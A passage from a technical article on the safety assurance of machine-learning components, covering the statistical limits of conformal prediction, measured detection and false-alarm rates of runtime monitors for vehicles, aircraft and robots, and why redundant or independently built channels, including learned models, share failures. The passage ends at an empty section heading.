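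Conformal prediction does not get around the demonstration limit, because the 3/n rule still applies. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that the actual error probability is below 10⁻⁴ needs 30,000 calibration cases and has to use their highest score as the threshold. A larger calibration set makes the result more predictable. With α = 10⁻⁴ and 99,999 cases, the actual error probability is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 95 percent of calibration sets.

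### Rare classes and individual inputs

The guarantee is also an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90 and 10 percent of a population. If the sets always contain the truth for the first group and never for the second, they still meet a 90 percent coverage guarantee. Similarly, a detector with α = 10⁻³ could meet its guarantee and overlook every person in a wheelchair if such people appear in one image out of 2,000.

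With the simple score in the example above, prediction sets tend to leave out the true class too often for difficult groups of inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an alternative score that adds up the softmax values from the most likely class down to the true one. In practice this often spreads the errors more evenly across groups, but it gives no guarantee for any particular group.

No method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data. Vovk proved in 2012 that if inputs vary continuously, such a method would have to include each possible answer with a probability of at least 1 − α for almost every input. Because the same image practically never occurs twice, the calibration data contain no information about a new image's label unless we assume that similar images have similar labels.

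Barber and colleagues later examined a milder requirement, that coverage hold for every group that makes up at least a share δ of inputs. They found that a developer can do little better than run the ordinary method with α · δ in place of α. An error probability of 10⁻⁴ in every group that makes up at least 1 percent of inputs then requires α = 10⁻⁶ and about a million calibration cases.

If developers can name the groups in advance, they can calibrate each one separately. In class-wise calibration, every class has its own threshold, and the prediction set includes a class if its score is within that threshold. The guarantee then holds for each class, but each class needs its own 1/α − 1 calibration cases. For α = 10⁻⁴, a class for people in wheelchairs needs 9,999 images. A random collection would need about 20 million images to include that many. Developers can instead collect them deliberately,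 provided they resemble the images the detector will process in use.

Coverage also treats all errors as equally serious. Conformal risk control instead limits an average loss, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector overlooks in an image. The developer chooses the least cautious setting for which

(n · average loss on the calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. The method assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. If B is 1, α again has to be at least 1/(n + 1). If missing a pedestrian counts 100 times as much as missing a post, B is 100 and the minimum rises to 100/(n + 1).

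### Warning systems for drivers and test pilots

For a warning system, the class that matters is the unsafe situation. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrated a driver alert on unsafe situations alone. An existing program forecasts the movements of nearby vehicles, and the alert system calculates how close they will come. It compares this distance with the forecasts for past unsafe situations, and warns the driver unless the new distance is greater than in nearly all of them. With M unsafe situations for calibration, the probability that an unsafe situation passes without a warning is at most

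ε + 1/(M + 1)

where ε is a setting that the developer chooses. Bringing this limit down to 5 percent takes at least 20 unsafe situations, and in practice about 30 for few false alarms.

Luo and colleagues tested the alert on two sets of recorded drives, using 50 to 70 unsafe situations for calibration and target miss rates between 2 and 10 percent. The miss rates stayed within the theoretical limit. On the recordings from Boston and Singapore, false alarms occurred in well under 1 percent of safe situations. Luo and colleagues also applied the method to a robot that picks up objects. With a target of 5 percent, the system missed 5 percent of failed grasps and gave false alarms for 11 percent of good ones. With a target of 10 percent, it missed 10 percent of failed grasps and gave false alarms for 4 percent of good ones.

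When the researchers replaced the robot's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system gave false alarms for 90 to 95 percent of good grasps. Even a good score produces many false alarms when there are too few calibration cases for a strict target. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the order of the scores, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (M + 1)ε, where ε is now the guaranteed miss rate. With 50 unsafe situations (M = 50) and a guaranteed miss rate of 10⁻⁴, the driver would get a warning in at least 99.49 percent of safe situations.

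The paper presents the small number of calibration cases as the method's main advantage. It argues that standard learning theory needs a number proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. This comparison overstates the reduction because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 600 unsafe situations to show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent. A developer can get the same confidence with 59 unsafe situations by setting the threshold at the most extreme of them. The conformal method reduces the number to about 20 by giving up the 95 percent confidence.

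Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, applied class-wise calibration to warnings for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers only partly know. They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot applies rudder one way for a second and then the other way. They varied the aircraft's parameters at random in each run and continued until they had 50 unsafe runs, in which the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The monitor forecasts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its three latest readings. It alerts the pilot if the forecast is too close to past unsafe runs compared with past safe ones.

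Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten sets of simulated runs and tested the monitor on 500 trajectories. Its average miss rate stayed below the target throughout. With 50 unsafe runs, the strictest target that leaves the monitor useful is 1/51, or about 2 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft's parameters are a random draw from the range used in the simulation. Pilots fly these tests to find out those parameters, so nobody can be sure beforehand that the assumption holds.

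In both studies, the miss rate is the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an unsafe situation. Targets of 2 to 10 percent are in the SIL 1 range. A target in the SIL 3 range would require at least 1,000 to 10,000 unsafe situations for calibration. Simulation can easily supply that many, but unsafe situations are rare in real drives.

### Successive moments of one trip

Moments from the same trip tend to resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable with moments from many different trips. Luo and colleagues point out that the guarantee can still hold for each moment individually. If the calibration cases come from different randomly chosen trips, a single moment from a new trip is exchangeable with them. But the misses can then cluster. In Pai's taxiing example, a detector with α = 0.1 for each image could leave the sign out of all twelve sets on one approach in ten and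 include it in every set on the others.

According to Luo and colleagues, clustered misses matter little to an individual driver, who will rarely be in more than one near-collision, but matter more to the operator of a large fleet, where many warnings could fail together. They repeated their driving experiment with 100 random splits of the data and found no sign of strongly correlated misses. However, they took only one trajectory from each scene, so this experiment could not reveal clustering within a drive.

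Developers can avoid the problem by treating the whole trip as one case and scoring it by its worst moment. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, measured the drawback of this approach. Their monitor estimates distances to other road users from images, subtracts a safety margin, and certifies a moment as safe if the remaining distance is sufficient. They set α to 0.1 and calibrated the margin on 1,066 nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings.

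One of their rules required enough space ahead and on both sides, and the vehicle met it at almost every moment of the test scenes. The monitor certified 77 percent of moments as safe when its margin was valid for one random moment in each scene, but only 33 percent when the margin was valid for all moments of a scene together. For a second design, which estimates only the current distances and records earlier ones, the certified share fell from 68 to 43 percent. There were enough scenes for an α of about 10⁻³, but the margins would have been at least as wide, so the monitor could not have certified more moments.

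### When conditions change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not. It gives each calibration case a weight equal to its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the calibration data. If 2 percent of calibration images and 10 percent of images in use have low sun, each low-sun calibration image gets a weight of 5.

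The weights make strict targets harder to reach. The set for a new image is informative only if that image's own weight is at most a fraction α of the total weight. For a low-sun image and α = 10⁻⁴, this requires about 50,000 calibration cases instead of 9,999. The developer also needs to know how often each condition occurs in use, and cannot give weight to a condition missing from the calibration data.

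Another method, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no knowledge of how conditions change. It adjusts α after every prediction:

next α = current α + γ · (target α − e)

Here e is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. The sets grow after a miss and gradually shrink while there are no misses. Over a long period, the average error rate approaches the target, even if conditions change arbitrarily. However, the system must receive the true answer soon after each prediction. A car can check a forecast of another vehicle's position a second later, but it may never receive evidence that it overlooked a sign.

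The method also responds only after a miss, and at strict targets it recovers slowly. With a target of 10⁻⁴ and a step size of 0.005, the average error rate is guaranteed to be within 10⁻⁴ of the target only after about two million predictions. A single miss lowers the current α to about −0.005, and the prediction sets then contain every answer until α is positive again, which takes about 9,800 predictions, or 16 minutes at ten images a second. A step size of 10⁻⁵ avoids this interruption if there are enough calibration cases, but the same guarantee then takes a billion predictions.

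## Runtime monitors

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when conditions change. A runtime monitor is meant to detect such problems as they arise, reject the component's output and trigger the fallback. In the tests below, monitors caught between half and nine-tenths of failures, which lowers the failure rate by a factor of two to fifteen. Several also rejected a third of correct outputs.

### What a monitor can watch

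*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies monitors by the kind of problem they check for. Its example is a network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft.

An operating-condition monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain. Here it takes the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and compares them with fixed limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. If any value is outside its limits, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it. Engineers can verify such a monitor because it applies explicit rules.

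An unfamiliar-input monitor looks for images that differ from the training data, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. The version in this example measures each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). The developers fit a curve to the distribution of each property over the training images. The monitor rejects a new image if any property falls in the extreme tails of its curve, for example the outermost 1 percent.

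A model-error monitor checks the network's internal activity or output for signs that its answer is wrong. For every correct detection in the training set, Dario and colleagues record the numbers in the last layer before the output. They sort these records into groups and note the range of each number within a group, which gives each group a box of normal values. Their monitor rejects a new detection if its numbers lie outside all the boxes. Thresholds on the model's confidence, as in selective classification, are also model-error monitors.

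### A test on runway images

Three measures describe how well a monitor works:

safety gain = wrong outputs that the monitor rejects / all inputs

residual hazard = wrong outputs that the monitor accepts / all inputs

availability cost = correct outputs that the monitor rejects / all inputs

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the component's error rate without a monitor.

Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box whose overlap with the true one was less than 70 percent of the area the two boxes cover together. The table gives their results and the error rate among accepted images, which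 is calculated from those results.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions + unfamiliar inputs | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
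| Operating conditions + model errors | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs + model errors | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other because their safety gains nearly add up, but their false alarms nearly add up too. Together, the three monitors rejected 41 percent of the images and caught 48 percent of the errors, whereas rejecting 41 percent at random would have caught 41 percent. The error rate fell only from 20.2 percent on all images to 17.7 percent on the accepted ones. The model-error monitor was the most selective, with errors making up 38 percent of its rejections, compared with about 22 percent for each of the other two and 20 percent for random rejection.

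The monitor may reduce availability less in service than it did in the test. About a fifth of the test images came from positions outside the permitted limits, where the monitor is supposed to reject them even if the network is right. An aircraft on a normal approach would probably spend less time outside those limits.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels of severity. The operating-condition monitor cannot detect these changes because the position data stay the same. The next table shows the results for medium severity. Each cell for a monitor gives the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, in that order, as percentages.

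| Disturbance | Error without monitor | Unfamiliar inputs | Model errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45.1 | 44.6 / 0.5 / 53.7 | 12.8 / 32.3 / 9.0 | 44.7 / 0.5 / 53.9 |
| Defocus blur | 42.1 | 42.1 / 0.0 / 57.9 | 9.4 / 32.7 / 11.6 | 42.1 / 0.0 / 57.9 |
| Fog | 26.1 | 19.9 / 6.2 / 58.7 | 5.7 / 20.4 / 8.6 | 21.1 / 5.0 / 60.2 |
| Frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 / 32.7 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 32.6 / 10.8 | 11.2 / 27.5 / 21.4 |
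| Noise | 60.0 | 60.0 / 0.0 / 40.0 | 3.7 / 56.3 / 14.6 | 60.0 / 0.0 / 40.0 |

The unfamiliar-input monitor left almost no errors under brightness, defocus blur and noise because it rejected at least 98 percent of those images. In fog it rejected 79 percent, and the network was wrong on 29 percent of the rest, slightly more than the 26 percent without a monitor. With frosted blur, the error rate among accepted images also rose, from 38.6 to 40.6 percent. The monitor can detect some bad conditions, but within a condition it does not selectively reject the images that the network gets wrong.

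Dario and colleagues consider many rejections acceptable here because such disturbances are rare and their operational design domain excludes fog. They still conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

### What a detection rate is worth

If a component fails with probability p per demand, and the monitor catches a share d of the failures, the residual failure probability is

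p · (1 − d)

If the fallback always works, a component that fails once in 100 demands, with a monitor that catches 93.5 percent of failures, still fails dangerously 6.5 times in 10,000 demands. The monitor moves the component from the edge of SIL 2 into the SIL 3 range, which is a useful improvement. But reaching 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per demand would require a monitor that misses at most one failure in 100,000.

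By the 3/n rule, showing such a low miss rate takes about 300,000 independent failures with none missed. A component that fails once in 100 demands needs 30 million demands to produce that many failures. Testing the component and monitor together would take the same number of demands, with no failures of the combined system. Testing the monitor separately therefore saves effort only if testers can produce failures faster than they occur in operation, for example in simulation, and those failures resemble the real ones.

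*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes FAME, a framework that turns a written safety rule into a small program that checks a component's outputs over time. Yang and Wang tested it on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of images. In 100 runs with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures, or 93.5 percent.

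The detection rate is based on only 31 failures, so its exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 78.6 to 99.2 percent. For a component that fails once in 100 demands, the residual failure probability could be between 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.1 × 10⁻³. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. They give no false-alarm rate for the difficult runs.

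The test also favoured the monitor, because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a breach of the same rule that the monitor checks. In one failure, the detector's confidence dropped for three images while a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, but the detector never lost the person completely. In another, glare made it miss a pedestrian for 12 images. The monitor flagged this miss because the detector had been tracking the person beforehand. There would be no such earlier track for a pedestrian whom the detector never recognised.

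This is close to what happened in the two failures the monitor missed, where the detector labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute these misses to a gap in the rules and propose a new rule that forbids labelling a true pedestrian as a statue. The monitor could not apply that rule on the road, where the object's true class is unknown.

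### Failure detectors for robots

Robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations give monitors more failures to work on, because they fail often. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present FIPER, a monitor that needs examples only of successful runs. It calculates two scores:

1. For unfamiliar observations, it uses a network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. The more their outputs differ on a new observation, the less familiar it is.
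2. For uncertain actions, it lets the robot's control network generate many possible next movements from the same observation and measures how widely they scatter. A few tight clusters are normal, since a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

FIPER adds up each score over a short time window and raises an alarm if both sums exceed their thresholds. The researchers tested it on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and pushing a chair, and altered objects or starting positions to provoke failures. They also tried raising the alarm when either sum exceeded its threshold, and compared three ways of setting the thresholds.

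| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Simple, varies over time | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores | Conformal, varies over time | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either score | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either score | Conformal, varies over time | 98% | 82% |
| Either score | Simple, varies over time | 100% | 95% |

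The only version that caught every failure also raised an alarm in almost every successful run. Römer and colleagues chose the version in the first row as the best compromise between accuracy and early warning. The conformal thresholds were meant to limit false alarms to between 1 and 10 percent. The measured rates were higher, probably because the guarantee holds only when conditions stay the same.

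Later work monitors vision-language-action models, which control a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict failure from such a model's internal activity. To help the monitor cope with new conditions, they added runs with extra objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but not separate detection and false-alarm rates.

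On a real robot with the model π0, the additional data raised the F1 score, averaged over nine thresholds, from 0.41 to 0.54, but predicting failure in every run would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. With a second model on the same robot, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. A developer would never choose some of the nine thresholds, so the best one may score considerably higher than these averages.

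*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a monitor's performance drops on new tasks. Its monitor, VLA-TuG, also reads the model's internal activity, but learns only from the part of each failed run before the mistake. A failure counted as caught only if the alarm came no later than the mistake, and the monitor's score was the share of failures caught, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of a run would score 20 percent.

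In simulation, VLA-TuG scored 67 to 75 percent on tasks from its training data and 39 to 48 percent on unseen tasks. On a real robot, the score fell from 48 to 26 percent, not much better than random alarms. A simpler monitor compared the internal activity with past failures and successes. Its score fell from 71 to 16 percent when the robot needed a skill missing from the training data.

Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated the monitor to guarantee both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early detection rate. In four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target, their procedure found no threshold guaranteed to meet both. The thresholds it found in the other experiments always met both targets on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, they met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86 percent of experiments and the detection target in 57 to 90 percent.

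### Why monitors miss failures

An unfamiliar input is only a rough sign of an error. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs. The network cannot label the dog correctly, so a monitor should reject the image. But a pedestrian detector trained on summer images may still recognise people in winter coats, in which case rejecting the image prevents no error. Guérin and colleagues therefore argued in 2023 that developers should judge monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs.

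Networks also make errors on familiar inputs. In the runway experiment, the operating-condition and unfamiliar-input monitors together left 12.7 of the original 20.2 percentage points of error, so 63 percent of the errors were on images that both monitors accepted. A more sensitive unfamiliar-input monitor might have rejected more of these images. But if half of a component's failures happen on truly familiar inputs, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can at most halve the failure rate.

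In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can detect unfamiliar inputs well in every case. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike, the best boundary between them depends on how the unfamiliar ones are distributed, and an algorithm cannot learn this from training data that contain only familiar inputs. The paper also gives conditions under which learning is possible. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee of detecting anything new, but not a reliable monitor for a known list of disturbances, such as fog or a dirty lens.

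Model-error monitors avoid this problem because they are designed to detect errors directly, but that can be as difficult as the original task. Suppose a detector answers only "person" or "no person" and is wrong once in 100 images. If a monitor caught nearly all of these errors and rejected only one correct answer in 1,000, a developer could reverse every rejected answer and get a detector that is wrong about once in 1,000 images, or a tenth as often. If the monitor uses the same image as the detector, there is no obvious reason to expect that developers who could not build the better detector could build the monitor. A monitor that may reject many correct answers is easier to build, which helps explain why high detection rates tend to come with many false alarms.

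Some model-error monitors do better than the one in the runway experiment. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) reran SelfChecker. This monitor raises an alarm when most of a network's inner layers point to a different class than its final answer. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, SelfChecker caught 64 percent of the network's 1,955 errors and rejected 3 percent of its correct answers. The error rate fell from 19.6 percent of all images to 8.3 percent of accepted images.

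The same study only partly reproduced the results of another monitor, DeepInfer. When the researchers reran it on 29 small networks, it accepted every answer from three of them, although between 19 and 50 percent of those answers were wrong. A monitor's published detection rate may not hold for a different network, so developers have to measure it again for their own.

### False alarms when failures are rare

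The robots in these tests failed often, which makes the monitors' alarms look more informative than they would be for a good component. If failures have probability π, and the monitor catches a share d of them and gives false alarms in a share f of the other cases, the share of alarms that are true is

π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f)

Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to tell operators how likely an alarm is to be true. With their guaranteed rates, at least 58 to 71 percent of alarms would be true, depending on the target. The table applies the formula to FIPER's rates and to those of a monitor that catches as many failures with far fewer false alarms.

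| Failure probability | True alarms with d = 91%, f = 35% | True alarms with d = 91%, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 72% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.9% |

If the component fails once in 10,000 demands, even the better monitor gives about 110 false alarms for each true one. Improving the component therefore makes each alarm less likely to be true, unless the false-alarm rate falls in proportion.

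False alarms also limit how safe the system can be, because each one triggers the fallback. If 1 percent of demands lead to a false alarm, and the fallback fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, false alarms alone cause a dangerous failure in one in 100,000 demands. That is 100 times the target of 10⁻⁷, even if the monitor catches every real failure.

### Monitors that check a physical property

These limits apply mainly to monitors that learn from data or depend on the component's own output. A monitor with its own sensor can check a physical quantity instead. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile robot that must not hit people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor stops the robot if that distance is shorter than the robot's braking distance. The monitor does not have to distinguish people from boxes, so it needs no training data, and an unfamiliar object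 makes little difference.

Counting only hardware faults, such a monitor could plausibly miss fewer than one failure in 100,000. If its laser and electronics fail at random once in a million hours on average, and a self-test every ten hours reveals any fault, then a fault goes undetected for five hours on average. The chance that the monitor is out of order when the robot needs it is therefore about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers can support this figure with ordinary hardware records, and they can test the monitor's comparison of two distances far more thoroughly than a neural network. But the figure leaves out obstacles that the laser cannot detect, such as a glass door or an object below its beam, and circumstances that make the monitor and the learned component fail together.

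Simple rules alone do not make a monitor effective. FAME's program is also simple and may be free of faults, but it depends on the output of the detector it is supposed to check. The operating-condition monitor for landing uses separate sensors, yet 77 percent of the network's errors occurred while the aircraft was within the permitted limits. The laser check works better because it directly detects the danger, an obstacle within the braking distance.

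For many tasks, no such property is available. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a car's emergency braking system may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser alone cannot tell them apart. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs at least 12 metres to brake, and in city traffic there is often something within that distance, so the car would be of little use if the monitor stopped it for every object.

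Pai's sign detector could have a simple monitor if the airport had an accurate map of its signs. The monitor would compare the aircraft's position with the map and warn the crew if the network missed a sign on the map. But such a monitor could give the alert without the network, which would then be useful only for signs missing from the map, where the monitor cannot check it.

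## Combining safeguards and redundant channels

A monitor that catches nine failures in ten lowers the failure rate by a factor of ten, but many safety targets require a factor of a thousand or more. Redundant channels could achieve that if their failures were independent, because their failure probabilities would then multiply. Suppose that two obstacle detectors, each with its own camera and software, watch the same railway track, and the train brakes if either reports an obstacle. If each misses an obstacle with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and their failures are independent, both miss about one obstacle in a billion. But if the second detector also misses 1 percent of the obstacles that the first misses, the probability that both miss an obstacle is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times higher.

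### What a second channel can add

The probability that two channels A and B fail on the same demand is

P(A and B fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is zero if the failures are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. For two channels with the same small failure probability p, the covariance is about ρ · p, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With a correlation of 0.01, adding the second channel therefore reduces the probability of failure by at most a factor of 100, however reliable each channel is.

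Testers can hardly rule out a correlation that small. For the two detectors to reach 10⁻⁹ together, no more than about one in 32,000 of one detector's failures may coincide with a failure of the other. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes nearly 100,000 failures without a coincidence, which means about three billion demands, as many as testing the pair as a whole would take. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* made the same point about separately written programs, and considered the other arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

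### Why separately built channels fail together

The theory of shared failures comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and a voter adopts the majority's answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, described each input x by its difficulty θ(x), the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so the average over all inputs is

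P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Therefore, even teams that never communicate will produce programs that, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts. A particular pair may do better, and could even have no failures in common.

The same reasoning applies to detectors. Suppose that 99 percent of inputs are easy, and a detector fails on each with probability 10⁻⁴. The other 1 percent are hard, such as pedestrians in the dark, and it fails on each with probability 0.3. One detector then fails on 3.1 × 10⁻³ of all inputs. If two such detectors failed independently, they would fail together on about 10⁻⁵ of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.01 × 0.3², or 9 × 10⁻⁴. The table extends the calculation to more channels, for a system that fails only if all of them do.

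| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with 1% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Each additional channel removes only 70 percent of the remaining failures, but in this example enough channels could bring the failure rate as close to zero as desired. If every channel failed on some inputs, such as images with no trace of the person, the failure rate could not fall below the share of those inputs. A majority vote, which designers often choose to avoid false alarms, helps even less. At least two of three detectors fail on 21.6 percent of the hard inputs, so the system fails on 2.2 × 10⁻³ of all inputs, which is not much better than a single detector.

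Eckhardt and Lee calculated failure probabilities for several invented distributions of difficulty. In one, about 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes between 1 and 10 percent of programs to fail. The average failure probability of a single program is 2 × 10⁻⁴. To get below 10⁻⁹ by majority vote, a system would need 17 versions, instead of the five it would need if versions failed independently. In another example, a few inputs each cause at least half of all programs to fail, and majority voting can never reduce the failure probability below 5 × 10⁻⁶. In a third, the failure probability rises again beyond seven versions. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements to show which distribution was realistic.

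In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one test in 1,000.

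Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. In the published counts, a single program failed on an average of 702 tests and a pair failed together on an average of 13, so adding a second program made failures about 54 times rarer, compared with about 1,900 times if failures had been independent.

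Pairs of programs differed widely in how many failures they shared. One Californian program failed 97 tests, and a program from Virginia failed 94 of the same ones. Another Californian program failed 260 tests, none of which any Virginia program failed. Some shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when rounding matters. Three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these cases.

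Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application, in which the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and they did not claim that using several versions is useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the study, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method had long been too expensive for most projects, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models can write many versions cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they will probably share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

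### Deliberate diversity

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

This covariance can be negative, in which case the channels fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard for a camera, as in the example above, and a different 1 percent are hard for a radar. Both then fail on 6 × 10⁻⁷ of all inputs, a rate 16 times lower than for independent channels and about 1,500 times lower than for two similar cameras.

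A small overlap removes most of this advantage. If one input in 10,000 is hard for both sensors, the joint failure probability rises to about 10⁻⁵. Designers therefore have to find out how often the conditions that are difficult for each sensor occur together. This is easier than counting joint failures, because they can record the weather and light without waiting for either channel to fail.

Diversity can also decline during development. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. For example, if two teams debug their programs with the same test cases, both fix the failures those cases reveal and leave the same inputs untested. Training two networks on the same collection of difficult images may have the same effect.

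### Shared errors of learned models

Learned models have more ways to acquire the same errors than separately written programs, because they often share training images, labels and even initial weights. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the errors of image classifiers one image at a time. Convolutional networks, a common type for images, made very similar errors regardless of their architecture, but their errors overlapped with people's little more than chance would predict. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) found that networks made less correlated errors the more their training methods differed. A developer who wants a diverse second channel should therefore train that channel differently, because changing only the architecture may achieve little.

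*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options, two models choosing among the wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Identical wrong answers are especially dangerous in a redundant system because a voter that compares the answers detects no disagreement.

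Stronger models seem to share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found highly correlated errors among larger and more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this trend also holds for perception, the benefit of a second model shrinks as models improve. Suppose the error rate of each of two detectors falls from 5 to 1 percent, while the share of errors they have in common rises from 40 to 60 percent. Each detector's error rate then falls by a factor of 5, but the rate at which both fail together falls only from 2 to 0.6 percent, a factor of 3.3.

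Wrong test labels may explain part of the trend. Two perfect models would both be marked wrong on every mislabeled question, so they would appear to make exactly the same mistakes. As models improve, mislabeled questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Most of these measurements also come from models that were wrong on at least several percent of questions, so they are weak evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 demands.

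### Several safeguards on one component

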